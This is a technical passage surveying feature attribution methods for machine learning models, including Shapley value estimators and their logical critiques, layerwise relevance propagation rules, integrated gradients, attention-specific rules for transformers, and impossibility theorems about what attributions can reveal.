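Fumagalli and colleagues use the result to build an estimator, OddSHAP, that models only these differences. They compared it with ten other methods on eight tasks, allowing about 100 evaluations per feature, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. On a health survey with 79 features, its mean squared error was about a sixtieth of that from sampling random orders. For users who need many explanations quickly, *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second network to estimate the Shapley values in a single pass.

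Shapley value estimates vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the calculation five times for each of several models trained on diabetes data, without changing the models. When each marginal run used a new random set of 100 reference cases, two runs agreed on the three most important features in 77.0% of comparisons. Conditional runs with different random seeds agreed in 83.9%. Users should therefore repeat the calculation before reporting a ranking from a single run.

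*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduced provable bounds on Shapley values for neural networks. It adapts techniques that engineers use to prove that a network's output stays within safe limits. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all coalitions in one group and calculates lower and upper limits on their outputs by passing limits through the network layer by layer. It then splits the group into coalitions with and without a chosen feature, calculates tighter limits for each half, and keeps splitting. The total weight of each group has a simple formula, so at every stage the algorithm can combine the limits into guaranteed bounds on the Shapley values. If the network is linear across a whole group, the bounds for that group are exact and it needs no further splitting.

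On standard datasets, listing every coalition used up the computer's memory when there were more than 2^20, while VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2^25. On sonar data with 60 features, VeriSHAP bounded every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds. It could also compute exact values in 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 blocks, because v was the same for huge numbers of coalitions.

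The method found no tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features, and its worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Its main use may be to test faster estimators against exact values.

### Features that guarantee an output

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have argued since 2023 that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. Their argument depends on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is an explanation if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

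*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of true-or-false inputs.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. Two features, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal chance. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant.

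The average output is 0.75. The average is 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second leaves the average unchanged, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Shapley values therefore rank x2 above x1, the reverse of what the definition of relevance requires.

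The two features are independent, so the choice between marginal and conditional averages can't cause the problem. The problem also occurs when inputs can take more than two values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous function with limited steepness where the relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

However, the Shapley values in this example correctly describe how the features affect the expected output. Learning that x2 is 1 before learning x1 does raise it, and x1's effects do cancel. But the values can't be used to determine which features guarantee this output. This is a serious problem in practice, because a user may well take "importance" to mean exactly that. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and calls the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, partly because the approach counts coalitions that an explanation should exclude.

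Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing v. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A feature then gets a value of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the small example, the corrected values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

The corrected scores always sum to 1, so they lose information about size and can't divide a difference of 300 in an insurance premium. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction. The corrected scores also don't distinguish the three example functions. If 0 is a possible value of each input, only fixing both features guarantees an output of 4, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5) for all three.

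Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. For complex models, nuSHAP checks whether a set of features guarantees the prediction only within a sample of inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the two lists of top features was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, around 0.2 or lower on several larger datasets, and 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most important findings based on SHAP. The low overlap is a good reason to check which question a published ranking was meant to answer, but it isn't evidence that either tool is inaccurate.

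### Interactions and higher orders

Another way to extend Shapley values is to give groups of features their own numbers. An interaction index measures how much a group adds together beyond what its members add separately. For two features, the Shapley interaction index is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For the additive function, this expression equals 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and for both the product and the minimum it equals 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4. With more features, the index averages the same expression over coalitions of the other features.

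*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) uses such terms to build a series of explanations called n-Shapley values. At order 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. Order 2 also assigns values to pairs of features, and each higher order includes larger groups, until order d includes every group. At every order, the values and v(∅) sum to the output.

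Bordt and von Luxburg show that order d splits the function into a sum, with one term for each feature and each group of features. A feature's ordinary Shapley value is its own term, plus half of each pair term that includes it, a third of each triple term that includes it, and so on. In the product, the features' own terms are 0 and the pair term is 4, so each feature gets 2. In the additive function, each feature's own term is 2 and there is no pair term, so each feature also gets 2.

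This links Shapley values to generalized additive models (GAMs), which predict by adding up one curve per feature. People can understand a GAM by plotting its curves. A GAM of order 2 also allows terms for pairs of features, and higher orders allow larger groups. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values recover the terms of any GAM of order n or lower. The proof holds for the marginal version even when features are correlated, but for the conditional version only when they are independent.

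When a model has no interactions, plotting a feature's ordinary Shapley values against the feature's values over many cases traces the shape of its effect. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this by training a GAM, and the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve, including the jumps. In a model with interactions, the points scatter because cases with the same value of one feature differ in the others. The scatter disappears with high-order Shapley values, which give interactions their own terms.

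These explanations quickly become long. With 20 features, order 2 adds 190 pairs and order 3 adds 1,140 triples. Interactions among more features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested estimation on checkerboard patterns, which consist of a single interaction among several features. They could measure an interaction among three features precisely, but with seven they could only detect that one existed. When they used too few samples, the estimates included effects of individual features and small groups that weren't in the function.

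For the running example, order 2 gives these results:

| Function | x1 | x2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Order 2, the highest order for two features, distinguishes the additive function from the product and the minimum. No order distinguishes the product from the minimum, because both functions have the same outputs at all four points that the calculation uses.

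Changing the baseline can distinguish the functions, because it changes the points at which we evaluate them. With a baseline of (1, 0), the calculation includes the point (1, 1), where the product is 2 and the minimum is 4. The ordinary Shapley values are then (1, 2) for the additive function, (1, 3) for the product and (0, 4) for the minimum. As with the evaluation at (3, 1), this works because we already know the candidate functions.

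## How layerwise relevance propagation sends a prediction back to the inputs

Shapley values depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same values. Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses the network's weights and internal activity. It starts with the output score for one input and passes that score back layer by layer, dividing the amount at each unit among the units that fed into it. The amount a unit receives is its relevance, and the relevances of the input features are the attribution.

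### The propagation rule and conservation

Each unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called activations, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU. Let aⱼ be the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ the weight from unit j to unit k in the next layer. Let zⱼₖ be the contribution of j to k, which in the simplest case is aⱼ·wⱼₖ. If each unit k has relevance Rₖ, unit j receives

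Rⱼ = Σₖ ( zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ ) · Rₖ

The fraction is j's share of everything that flowed into k, and the outer sum adds up the relevance j receives from all the units it feeds. The shares for each k sum to 1, so k passes on all the relevance it received. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, and the attributions sum to the output f(x). In practice, this sum is often only approximate, because the bias also contributes to a unit and any relevance it receives goes no further, and because some rules discard relevance by design.

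Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate the procedure with a network that labels a photograph "rooster". They start from the score the network gives "rooster" before it converts its scores into probabilities, and the procedure assigns the most relevance to the head and comb. A user who wants to see the evidence for a different label can start from that label's score.

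### The main rules

LRP rules differ mostly when a unit receives both positive and negative contributions. Suppose a unit with no bias receives contributions of 6 and −4, so its activation is 2, and suppose its relevance is also 2.

| Rule | How it divides the relevance | Share for +6 | Share for −4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | In proportion to the contributions | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 2 | As LRP-0, but with ε added to the denominator | 3 | −2 | 1 |
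| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | As LRP-0, after multiplying positive contributions by 1 + γ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | α times the relevance to positive contributions, minus β times the relevance to negative ones | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 1 and β = 0 | Only to positive contributions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

LRP-0 is the simplest rule and treats positive and negative contributions equally, but it becomes unstable when they nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9 and the relevance still 2, LRP-0 would pass back 120 and −118. LRP-ε prevents this by enlarging the denominator, which also pushes the relevance of weak or contradictory contributions towards zero.

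LRP-γ and LRP-αβ suit convolutional layers, in which each unit processes a small patch of the image or of the previous layer's output. In a network with many such layers, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel had a positive or negative effect. Samek and colleagues consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, which these rules do by favouring positive contributions. In LRP-αβ, α − β must equal 1 to conserve relevance. The version with α = 1 and β = 0 has no parameter to tune, but if the starting score is positive, it never produces a negative attribution, so it can't show evidence against a label. LRP-γ approaches this version as γ grows.

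Users often apply different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for the very top layers of an image network, LRP-ε for the other upper layers, and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ for the lower ones. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest starting with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer. They also suggest trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best on a measure of explanation quality. A published heatmap is therefore hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which rule was used in each layer.

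### Relevance and slope

LRP computes how much of the output score reaches each feature when every unit divides its relevance according to the chosen rule. This differs from the slope. For x1 + 2·x2, the gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, whereas LRP-0 gives (2, 2) at the input (2, 1) and (10, 2) at the input (10, 1). A feature whose value is 0 gets no relevance from LRP-0, however steep the function is in that feature.

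Even so, on a ReLU network LRP-0 can be computed from the gradient. It equals gradient times input, the slope for each feature multiplied by the feature's value. To see why, suppose the relevance of every unit k in some layer is aₖ·cₖ, where cₖ is the slope of the output with respect to aₖ. This is true of the output itself, where the slope is 1. An inactive unit has an activation of 0 and passes nothing back. An active unit's activation equals the sum of its contributions, including the bias, so aₖ cancels the denominator:

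Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼ·wⱼₖ / aₖ ) · aₖ·cₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ·cₖ

The sums cover only active units. By the chain rule, the last sum is the slope of the output with respect to aⱼ, so the same statement holds one layer down, and so on down to the inputs. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this result to a 2016 paper.

LRP-0 therefore has the same weaknesses as the gradient, including its noise in deep networks. For example, the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat at x = 2 because its ReLU unit is inactive there, so LRP-0 assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant term and none to x.

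For the product 2·x1·x2 at (2, 1), the gradient is (2, 4), so gradient times input is (4, 4). These numbers sum to 8, although the output is 4. A ReLU network can approximate the product only if it has biases. If the network reproduces the slopes closely too, LRP-0 assigns about −4 to those biases. A user who sees only the attributions of the two features would miss this amount.

### Integrated gradients

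Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed another way to use gradients. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moves:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t·(x − x′) ) dt

These attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give x an attribution of 1, because the line crosses the part where the function rises. In practice, users approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at a few dozen or more points on the line. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues point out in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) that the method uses only points on this line and may miss important behaviour elsewhere.

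The line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2t, t). The gradient of the product at these points is (2t, 4t), which averages to (1, 2) along the line. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives (2, 2). For the minimum, 4·min(x1, x2), x2 is the smaller input along the whole line, so the gradient is always (0, 4) and the result is also (0, 4).

| Method | Additive: x1 + 2·x2 | Product: 2·x1·x2 | Minimum: 4·min(x1, x2) |
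|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |

Integrated gradients distinguish the minimum from the other two functions, but not the additive function from the product. Gradient times input gives a different result for each of the three, but the function 4·x2, which does not depend on x1, also gets (0, 4) from both gradient methods.

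### One function, two networks

Integrated gradients use only the slopes of the function, so they don't depend on how a network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues called this property implementation invariance and showed that LRP lacks it. For inputs that are zero or positive, two small networks both compute 4·min(x1, x2):

- Network A: 4·ReLU(x1) − 4·ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Network B: 4·ReLU(x2) − 4·ReLU(x2 − x1)

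At (2, 1), the hidden units of network A have activations of 2 and 1, and they contribute 8 and −4 to the output of 4. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 drops the −4 and assigns all the relevance to ReLU(x1). That unit's only input is x1, so the attribution is (4, 0). In network B, the hidden units have activations of 1 and 0 and contribute 4 and 0. The rule assigns all the relevance to ReLU(x2), so the attribution is (0, 4).

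The two networks have the same output and the same slopes at this point, but one attribution gives all the credit to x1 and the other gives it all to x2. The networks make identical predictions on data with no negative values, so training data of that kind can't be used to tell them apart. The result for network A is especially misleading for someone who wants to change the output, since small changes to x1 have no effect at this point.

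LRP-0 gives (0, 4) for both networks, as it must if it equals gradient times input. In network A, ReLU(x1) passes 8 to x1, while ReLU(x1 − x2) passes −8 to x1 and 4 to x2. The 8 and −8 cancel, matching the zero slope in x1, because LRP-0 keeps the negative contributions that the other rule discards.

Some differences in wiring are easy to remove. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) studies canonization, which rewrites a network into an equivalent standard form before applying LRP. A common step is to merge a batch-normalization layer, which rescales activations, into the layer next to it. Networks A and B contain no such layers, so this step would not change either network.

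Dependence on wiring is a serious fault if the user wants to know what function the network has learned, because the attribution then mixes properties of the function with arbitrary details of how the network was built. It is not a fault if the user wants to know how that particular network arrives at its output.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

Many rules satisfy conservation, so choosing one for LRP requires another reason. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) proposes deriving the rules from Taylor's theorem. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope there times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the reference point, called a root point, the slope terms divide the whole output among the inputs.

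A single Taylor expansion of an entire deep network works badly because the slopes are noisy and good root points are hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands the relevance of each unit separately. It assumes that the relevance of unit k is its activation times a constant cₖ. An active ReLU unit is linear, so the expansion has no higher-order terms. Unit j receives (aⱼ − ãⱼ)·wⱼₖ·cₖ from unit k, where ãⱼ is j's activation at the root point.

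Different root points lead to different rules. In the earlier example, with contributions of 6 and −4, setting all the inputs to zero gives the LRP-0 answer of (6, −4). Lowering only the input with the positive weight until the total reaches zero removes 2 from its contribution, which gives (2, 0), the LRP-αβ answer for α = 1 and β = 0. Lowering both inputs, with the positive one falling twice as fast in proportion, gives the LRP-γ answer of (3, −1). Samek and colleagues defend LRP-ε and LRP-γ on the grounds that their reference points are closer to the actual activations than LRP-0's. Versions of LRP-αβ with β above 0 have no derivation from a reference point.

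Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory fails no matter how one chooses the root points. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions within which its slopes are constant, and the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge that region, which can be tiny in deep networks. None of the standard rules keeps all its root points inside the region. On a random network with three layers and ten inputs, every rule they tested placed some outside. This is enough to refute a general claim that the rules satisfy the condition, but because the network was untrained, it doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

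Deep Taylor decomposition remains flawed even when its root points are valid. If the root points stay constant within a region, the result is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point, so the procedure adds nothing to gradient times input. If they change with the input, their rate of change enters the formula, and the theory restricts that rate so little that a suitable choice can produce any attribution. Deep Taylor decomposition has no theorem comparable to the one showing that Shapley values are the only solution to a stated set of axioms.

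Researchers also disagree about whether it is reasonable to treat cₖ as constant. Samek and colleagues argue that it is, because cₖ depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation. Sixt and Landgraf reply that cₖ can be constant only within a single linear region. The dilution argument makes the approximation plausible but does not limit its error.

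The critique grew out of a finding by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, that heatmaps from many methods of this kind do not depend on the weights in a network's later layers. With α = 1 and β = 0, the table of shares for each layer contains no negative numbers. Multiplying many such tables together produces one that turns almost any starting relevance into the same pattern, so the heatmap barely changes when the user asks about a different label.

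Leila Arras and colleagues disputed the importance of this finding in 2022. They used CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of geometric objects, and found that the same rule highlighted the objects each question was about. They suggested that the problem might arise mainly in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question changed the heatmap, but computing the heatmap for a wrong answer instead of the right one made no visible difference. This network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question can affect the heatmap even if those layers don't. The heatmaps therefore located the right object but didn't show why the network chose its answer.

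Using LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the top layers makes heatmaps respond to the label. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but note that the pattern within the convolutional layers stays fixed. If the last convolutional layer produces an 8-by-8 grid, the top layers can only make each of the 64 blocks stronger or weaker.

More recent work looks for other foundations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes attribution as a two-player game on the network's graph, in which gradients and the whole LRP-αβ family correspond to different equilibria. A user who wants robustness to noise, for example, chooses how much risk a player accepts. This puts the rules in one framework, but the user still has to decide which properties they want. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) writes LRP as a product of modified gradient matrices to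 study its numerical behaviour. The constants in the paper's bounds depend on the size of the weights for gradients and LRP-ε, but not for LRP-αβ. This is an argument that LRP-αβ is stable, but it doesn't show whether the rule answers the user's question.

### The hidden reference value in regression

LRP implicitly compares the output with zero, even though the user doesn't specify a baseline. This often makes sense in classification, because a score of zero can mark the boundary between two labels. Zero is rarely a useful comparison in regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as a price. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user should choose a reference value as part of the question, such as "Why does the model predict a price of 1,200 dollars for this item rather than the usual 1,000?"

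Their main example is an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900. The price is the higher bid, and a network can compute it as

½·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ½·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ½·ReLU(x2 − x1)

The three terms are 1,000, 100 and 0. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP gives the bidders 650 and 450. If the seller would not accept less than 1,000 and wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100, the answer should be the first bidder alone, since the second would not have met the minimum price. Subtracting 1,000 from the output doesn't help, because it changes only the final bias, which LRP leaves unexplained.

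Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to retrain the network to predict the difference from the reference value. The other, restructuring, rewrites the last layers so that they output exactly this difference. It explains only the part of each hidden activation below a common cap and assigns the rest to the reference. In the auction, a cap of 100 reduces the terms to 50, 50 and 0, and LRP then gives the bidders 77.5 and 22.5. This is closer to the intended answer of 100 and 0 than the result of scaling down the original attributions, which is about 59 and 41.

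They tested both remedies on five small datasets, measuring error against Shapley values. Restructuring reduced the mean squared error by more than 22% compared with scaling, and retraining reduced it by 17%. The errors for restructuring still ranged from about 0.12 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the error of random attributions with the correct total.

The reference value can change what a user learns from an attribution. When a network predicted age from a photograph of a 96-year-old, the whole face received relevance with a reference of 10 years, but mainly the area around the eyes did with a reference of 80. In a network that predicts the energy of molecules, individual atoms received most of the relevance with a reference of zero. After retraining with a reference based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, the chemical bonds stood out, and stronger bonds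 received more relevance.

Retraining also changes the model. When Letzgus and colleagues stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. An explanation of the retrained network may therefore not apply to the original. Restructuring avoids this problem because it leaves the function unchanged.

Letzgus and colleagues also report that raising γ, especially in the lower layers, brings LRP closer to Shapley values in practice. Networks A and B show that this doesn't always happen. If both layers of network A use LRP-γ, x2 gets 4/(1 + 2γ)² at (2, 1) and x1 gets the rest of the 4. As γ increases from 0, the attribution moves from (0, 4) to the Shapley values of (2, 2), which it reaches when γ is about 0.21, and then continues towards (4, 0). For network B, the attribution stays at (0, 4) for every γ.

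### Products and transformers

The standard rules assume that a unit adds up its inputs, but many networks also have units that multiply their inputs. Suppose a network computes 2·x1·x2 with a unit that multiplies x1 by x2. At (2, 1), dividing the relevance equally gives (2, 2), the same as the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Dividing it in proportion to the inputs gives about (2.67, 1.33). A third option is to treat one factor as a weight and assign all the relevance to the other, which gives (4, 0) or (0, 4).

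This choice first arose with LSTMs, sequence-processing networks whose "gates" multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. According to Samek and colleagues, experiments on standard LSTMs clearly favoured giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

The same problem arises in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from other tokens. To get the weights, the layer multiplies two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to produce scores. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. All of these vectors and weights depend on the input, so the standard rules don't cover the layer's two products or its softmax.

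CP-LRP, a method from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this ignores how the network computes those weights. They use deep Taylor decomposition to derive a rule for each operation. At a product, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. At the softmax, a score Zᵢ receives Zᵢ·(Rᵢ − Aᵢ·ΣR), where Aᵢ is the resulting attention weight, Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight and ΣR is the total relevance of all the weights. A positive score therefore receives positive relevance only if Rᵢ is more than the weight's proportional share of the total, Aᵢ·ΣR, while a negative score does so only if Rᵢ is less than that share.

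Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and report that its attributions were more faithful than those of earlier methods. AttnLRP also assigns relevance to units inside the network. In one example, they used it to find a neuron that contributed to the output "Arctic", and they changed the word to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching neurons off or on. Such interventions give stronger evidence than a heatmap because they directly test whether a unit affects the output.

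However, AttnLRP's attributions still depend on a network's wiring, even when the function it computes stays the same. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the example x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Multiplying x1 and x2 first gives the attributions (6, 6, 12), while multiplying x2 and x3 first gives (12, 6, 6). The paper also compares two versions of an attention network without softmax that have the same weights but multiply their matrices in a different order. On images of handwritten digits, the two versions' AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this reordering, so the experiment does not show how much wiring affects attributions there.

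You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the output. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. These figures don't settle which method is better, because leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing each input alone. For x1·x2·x3, it gives each input the full 24, since setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. In a test that removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the film sentences.

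In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that earlier versions of the rules ignored positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents token order. Relevance was lost there, which broke conservation. Their new rules keep that relevance and performed better on both images and text, including with LLaMA 3.

The main advantage of LRP is that it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are. Leave-one-out needs an extra forward pass for every token, integrated gradients need a gradient at every step along the line, and Shapley values usually need many more evaluations. Samek and colleagues report that LRP can produce hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

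Software can often implement LRP by changing how it calculates gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for forecasting models, multiplying each input by a modified gradient from a single backward pass. Usually, someone must write rules for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by applying rules to the basic operations that the software already records to calculate gradients. Its algorithm moves backwards through these operations and normally distributes an operation's relevance only after that operation has received all of it from later operations.

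Because LRP takes little compute, researchers can also use it as part of a larger procedure. *RelP* (2025) uses it in place of gradients to estimate how replacing an internal activation would change a language model's output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) scores tokens with AttnLRP's rules while a model runs, to try to reduce false statements in its output.

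## What attributions provably cannot tell apart

The additive, product and minimum functions respond differently when x1 rises, yet all three have Shapley values of (2, 2) at the input (2, 1). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such ties are a general problem for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, no way of reading these attributions reliably shows how it behaves near the input.

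### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as the result of a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input x, such as whether the output rises when a feature rises slightly. A test is any rule that takes the attribution at x and returns yes or no. A simple test returns yes if the feature's attribution is positive. Others could combine the attributions of all the features or involve randomness.

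Sensitivity and specificity measure how good a test is. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the test returns yes, among all models for which the true answer is yes. Specificity is the lowest probability that it returns no, among all models for which the true answer is no. Both are worst cases because the user doesn't know which model they have.

A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A test that ignores the attribution and returns yes with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution method can have a sum above 1 if the class of possible models is rich enough. For example, such a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1.

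Completeness means the same as before, but linearity here applies only to models that are sums of single-feature functions. The method must treat each function separately, as integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP do.

### The proof for one feature

When a model has only one feature, completeness determines the attribution:

φ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

The first term depends only on the output at x, while the second depends on f at the baseline cases, many of which usually lie far from x. We can therefore give the attribution any value we like by changing f away from x and leaving it unchanged nearby. If a fraction p of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x, raising f by c there raises the average by p·c and lowers the attribution by the same amount. If f must be continuous, it also needs a short ramp between the two regions, which slightly changes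 the c required.

Suppose the answer to the user's question is yes for one model and no for another. We can alter the first model far from x until its attribution equals the second's. Its behaviour near x hasn't changed, so the answer for it is still yes. The test receives the same number from both models, so it must return yes with the same probability, r, for both. Its sensitivity is then at most r and its specificity at most 1 − r, so they sum to at most 1.

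Suppose four networks predict a patient's risk using only the patient's potassium level. This patient's level is 5.0 millimoles per litre, and the reference patients all have levels between 3.5 and 4.5.

| Network | Average risk of reference patients | Risk at 4.9 | Risk at 5.0 | Risk at 5.1 | Attribution at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 19% | 20% | 21% | +10 |
| B | 10% | 21% | 20% | 19% | +10 |
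| C | 20% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 0 |
| D | 30% | 19% | 20% | 21% | −10 |

Networks A and B have the same attribution, but more potassium raises the predicted risk in A and lowers it in B. Networks A, C and D behave identically near the patient, yet their attributions are positive, zero and negative. Knowing the patient's predicted risk and the average risk as well doesn't distinguish A from B, because they agree on both. All four curves can be made of a few straight pieces, so small ReLU networks can compute them.

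The proof extends to several features by using models that are sums of one-feature functions. In such a model, each feature's attribution is the value of its function at x minus that function's average over the baseline. We can alter each function separately, so two models can have the same attributions for every feature and still behave differently near x. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over the whole class of models, so the limit applies to any class that contains these additive models, even if most of its other models have interactions.

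### Two common inferences that fail

Network B shows that a positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output. Published papers sometimes suggest that it does. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive Shapley value means that "the feature generally increases the output of the model". This is right if it means that the patient's actual value, compared with the values of reference patients, raised the prediction. But a patient with a higher value wouldn't necessarily have a higher predicted risk.

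Network C shows that an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the model is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a prominent medical study for inferring insensitivity in this way. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues investigated which entry requirements cancer trials could relax. They used the health records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer to emulate completed trials under different sets of criteria, and calculated a hazard ratio for each set. This ratio compares the death rate among patients on the trial drug with the rate in the comparison group, so a lower ratio favours the drug.

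*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a criterion's Shapley value in this study is its average effect on the hazard ratio when added to different combinations of the other criteria. The study interpreted a value near zero as a sign that the criterion had no effect, but effects in opposite directions can also average to zero. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.74 with criterion A alone, 0.80 with criterion B alone and 0.86 with both. Adding A first lowers the ratio by 0.06 and adding it after B raises it by 0.06, so A's Shapley value is 0. But removing A from a trial that uses both criteria would improve the ratio from 0.86 to 0.80.

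This doesn't refute the study's main result. Liu and colleagues also emulated the trials with broader criteria, and on average the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. Those figures don't depend on how anyone reads a Shapley value. The method remains in use, and *Data-driven trial design* applies it to asthma and chronic lung disease. A researcher who wants to drop one criterion can check the effect in the same way, by emulating the planned trial with and without it.

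### How often the inferences fail

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For models drawn from a simple class of polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign for the feature's local effect between 25% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The rate depends on which functions one considers likely. Suppose the model is a·x² + b·x, with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the attribution is a + b and the slope is 2a + b. These have opposite signs only about 10% of the time, so the range of 25% to 50% is not a general error rate for SHAP or integrated gradients.

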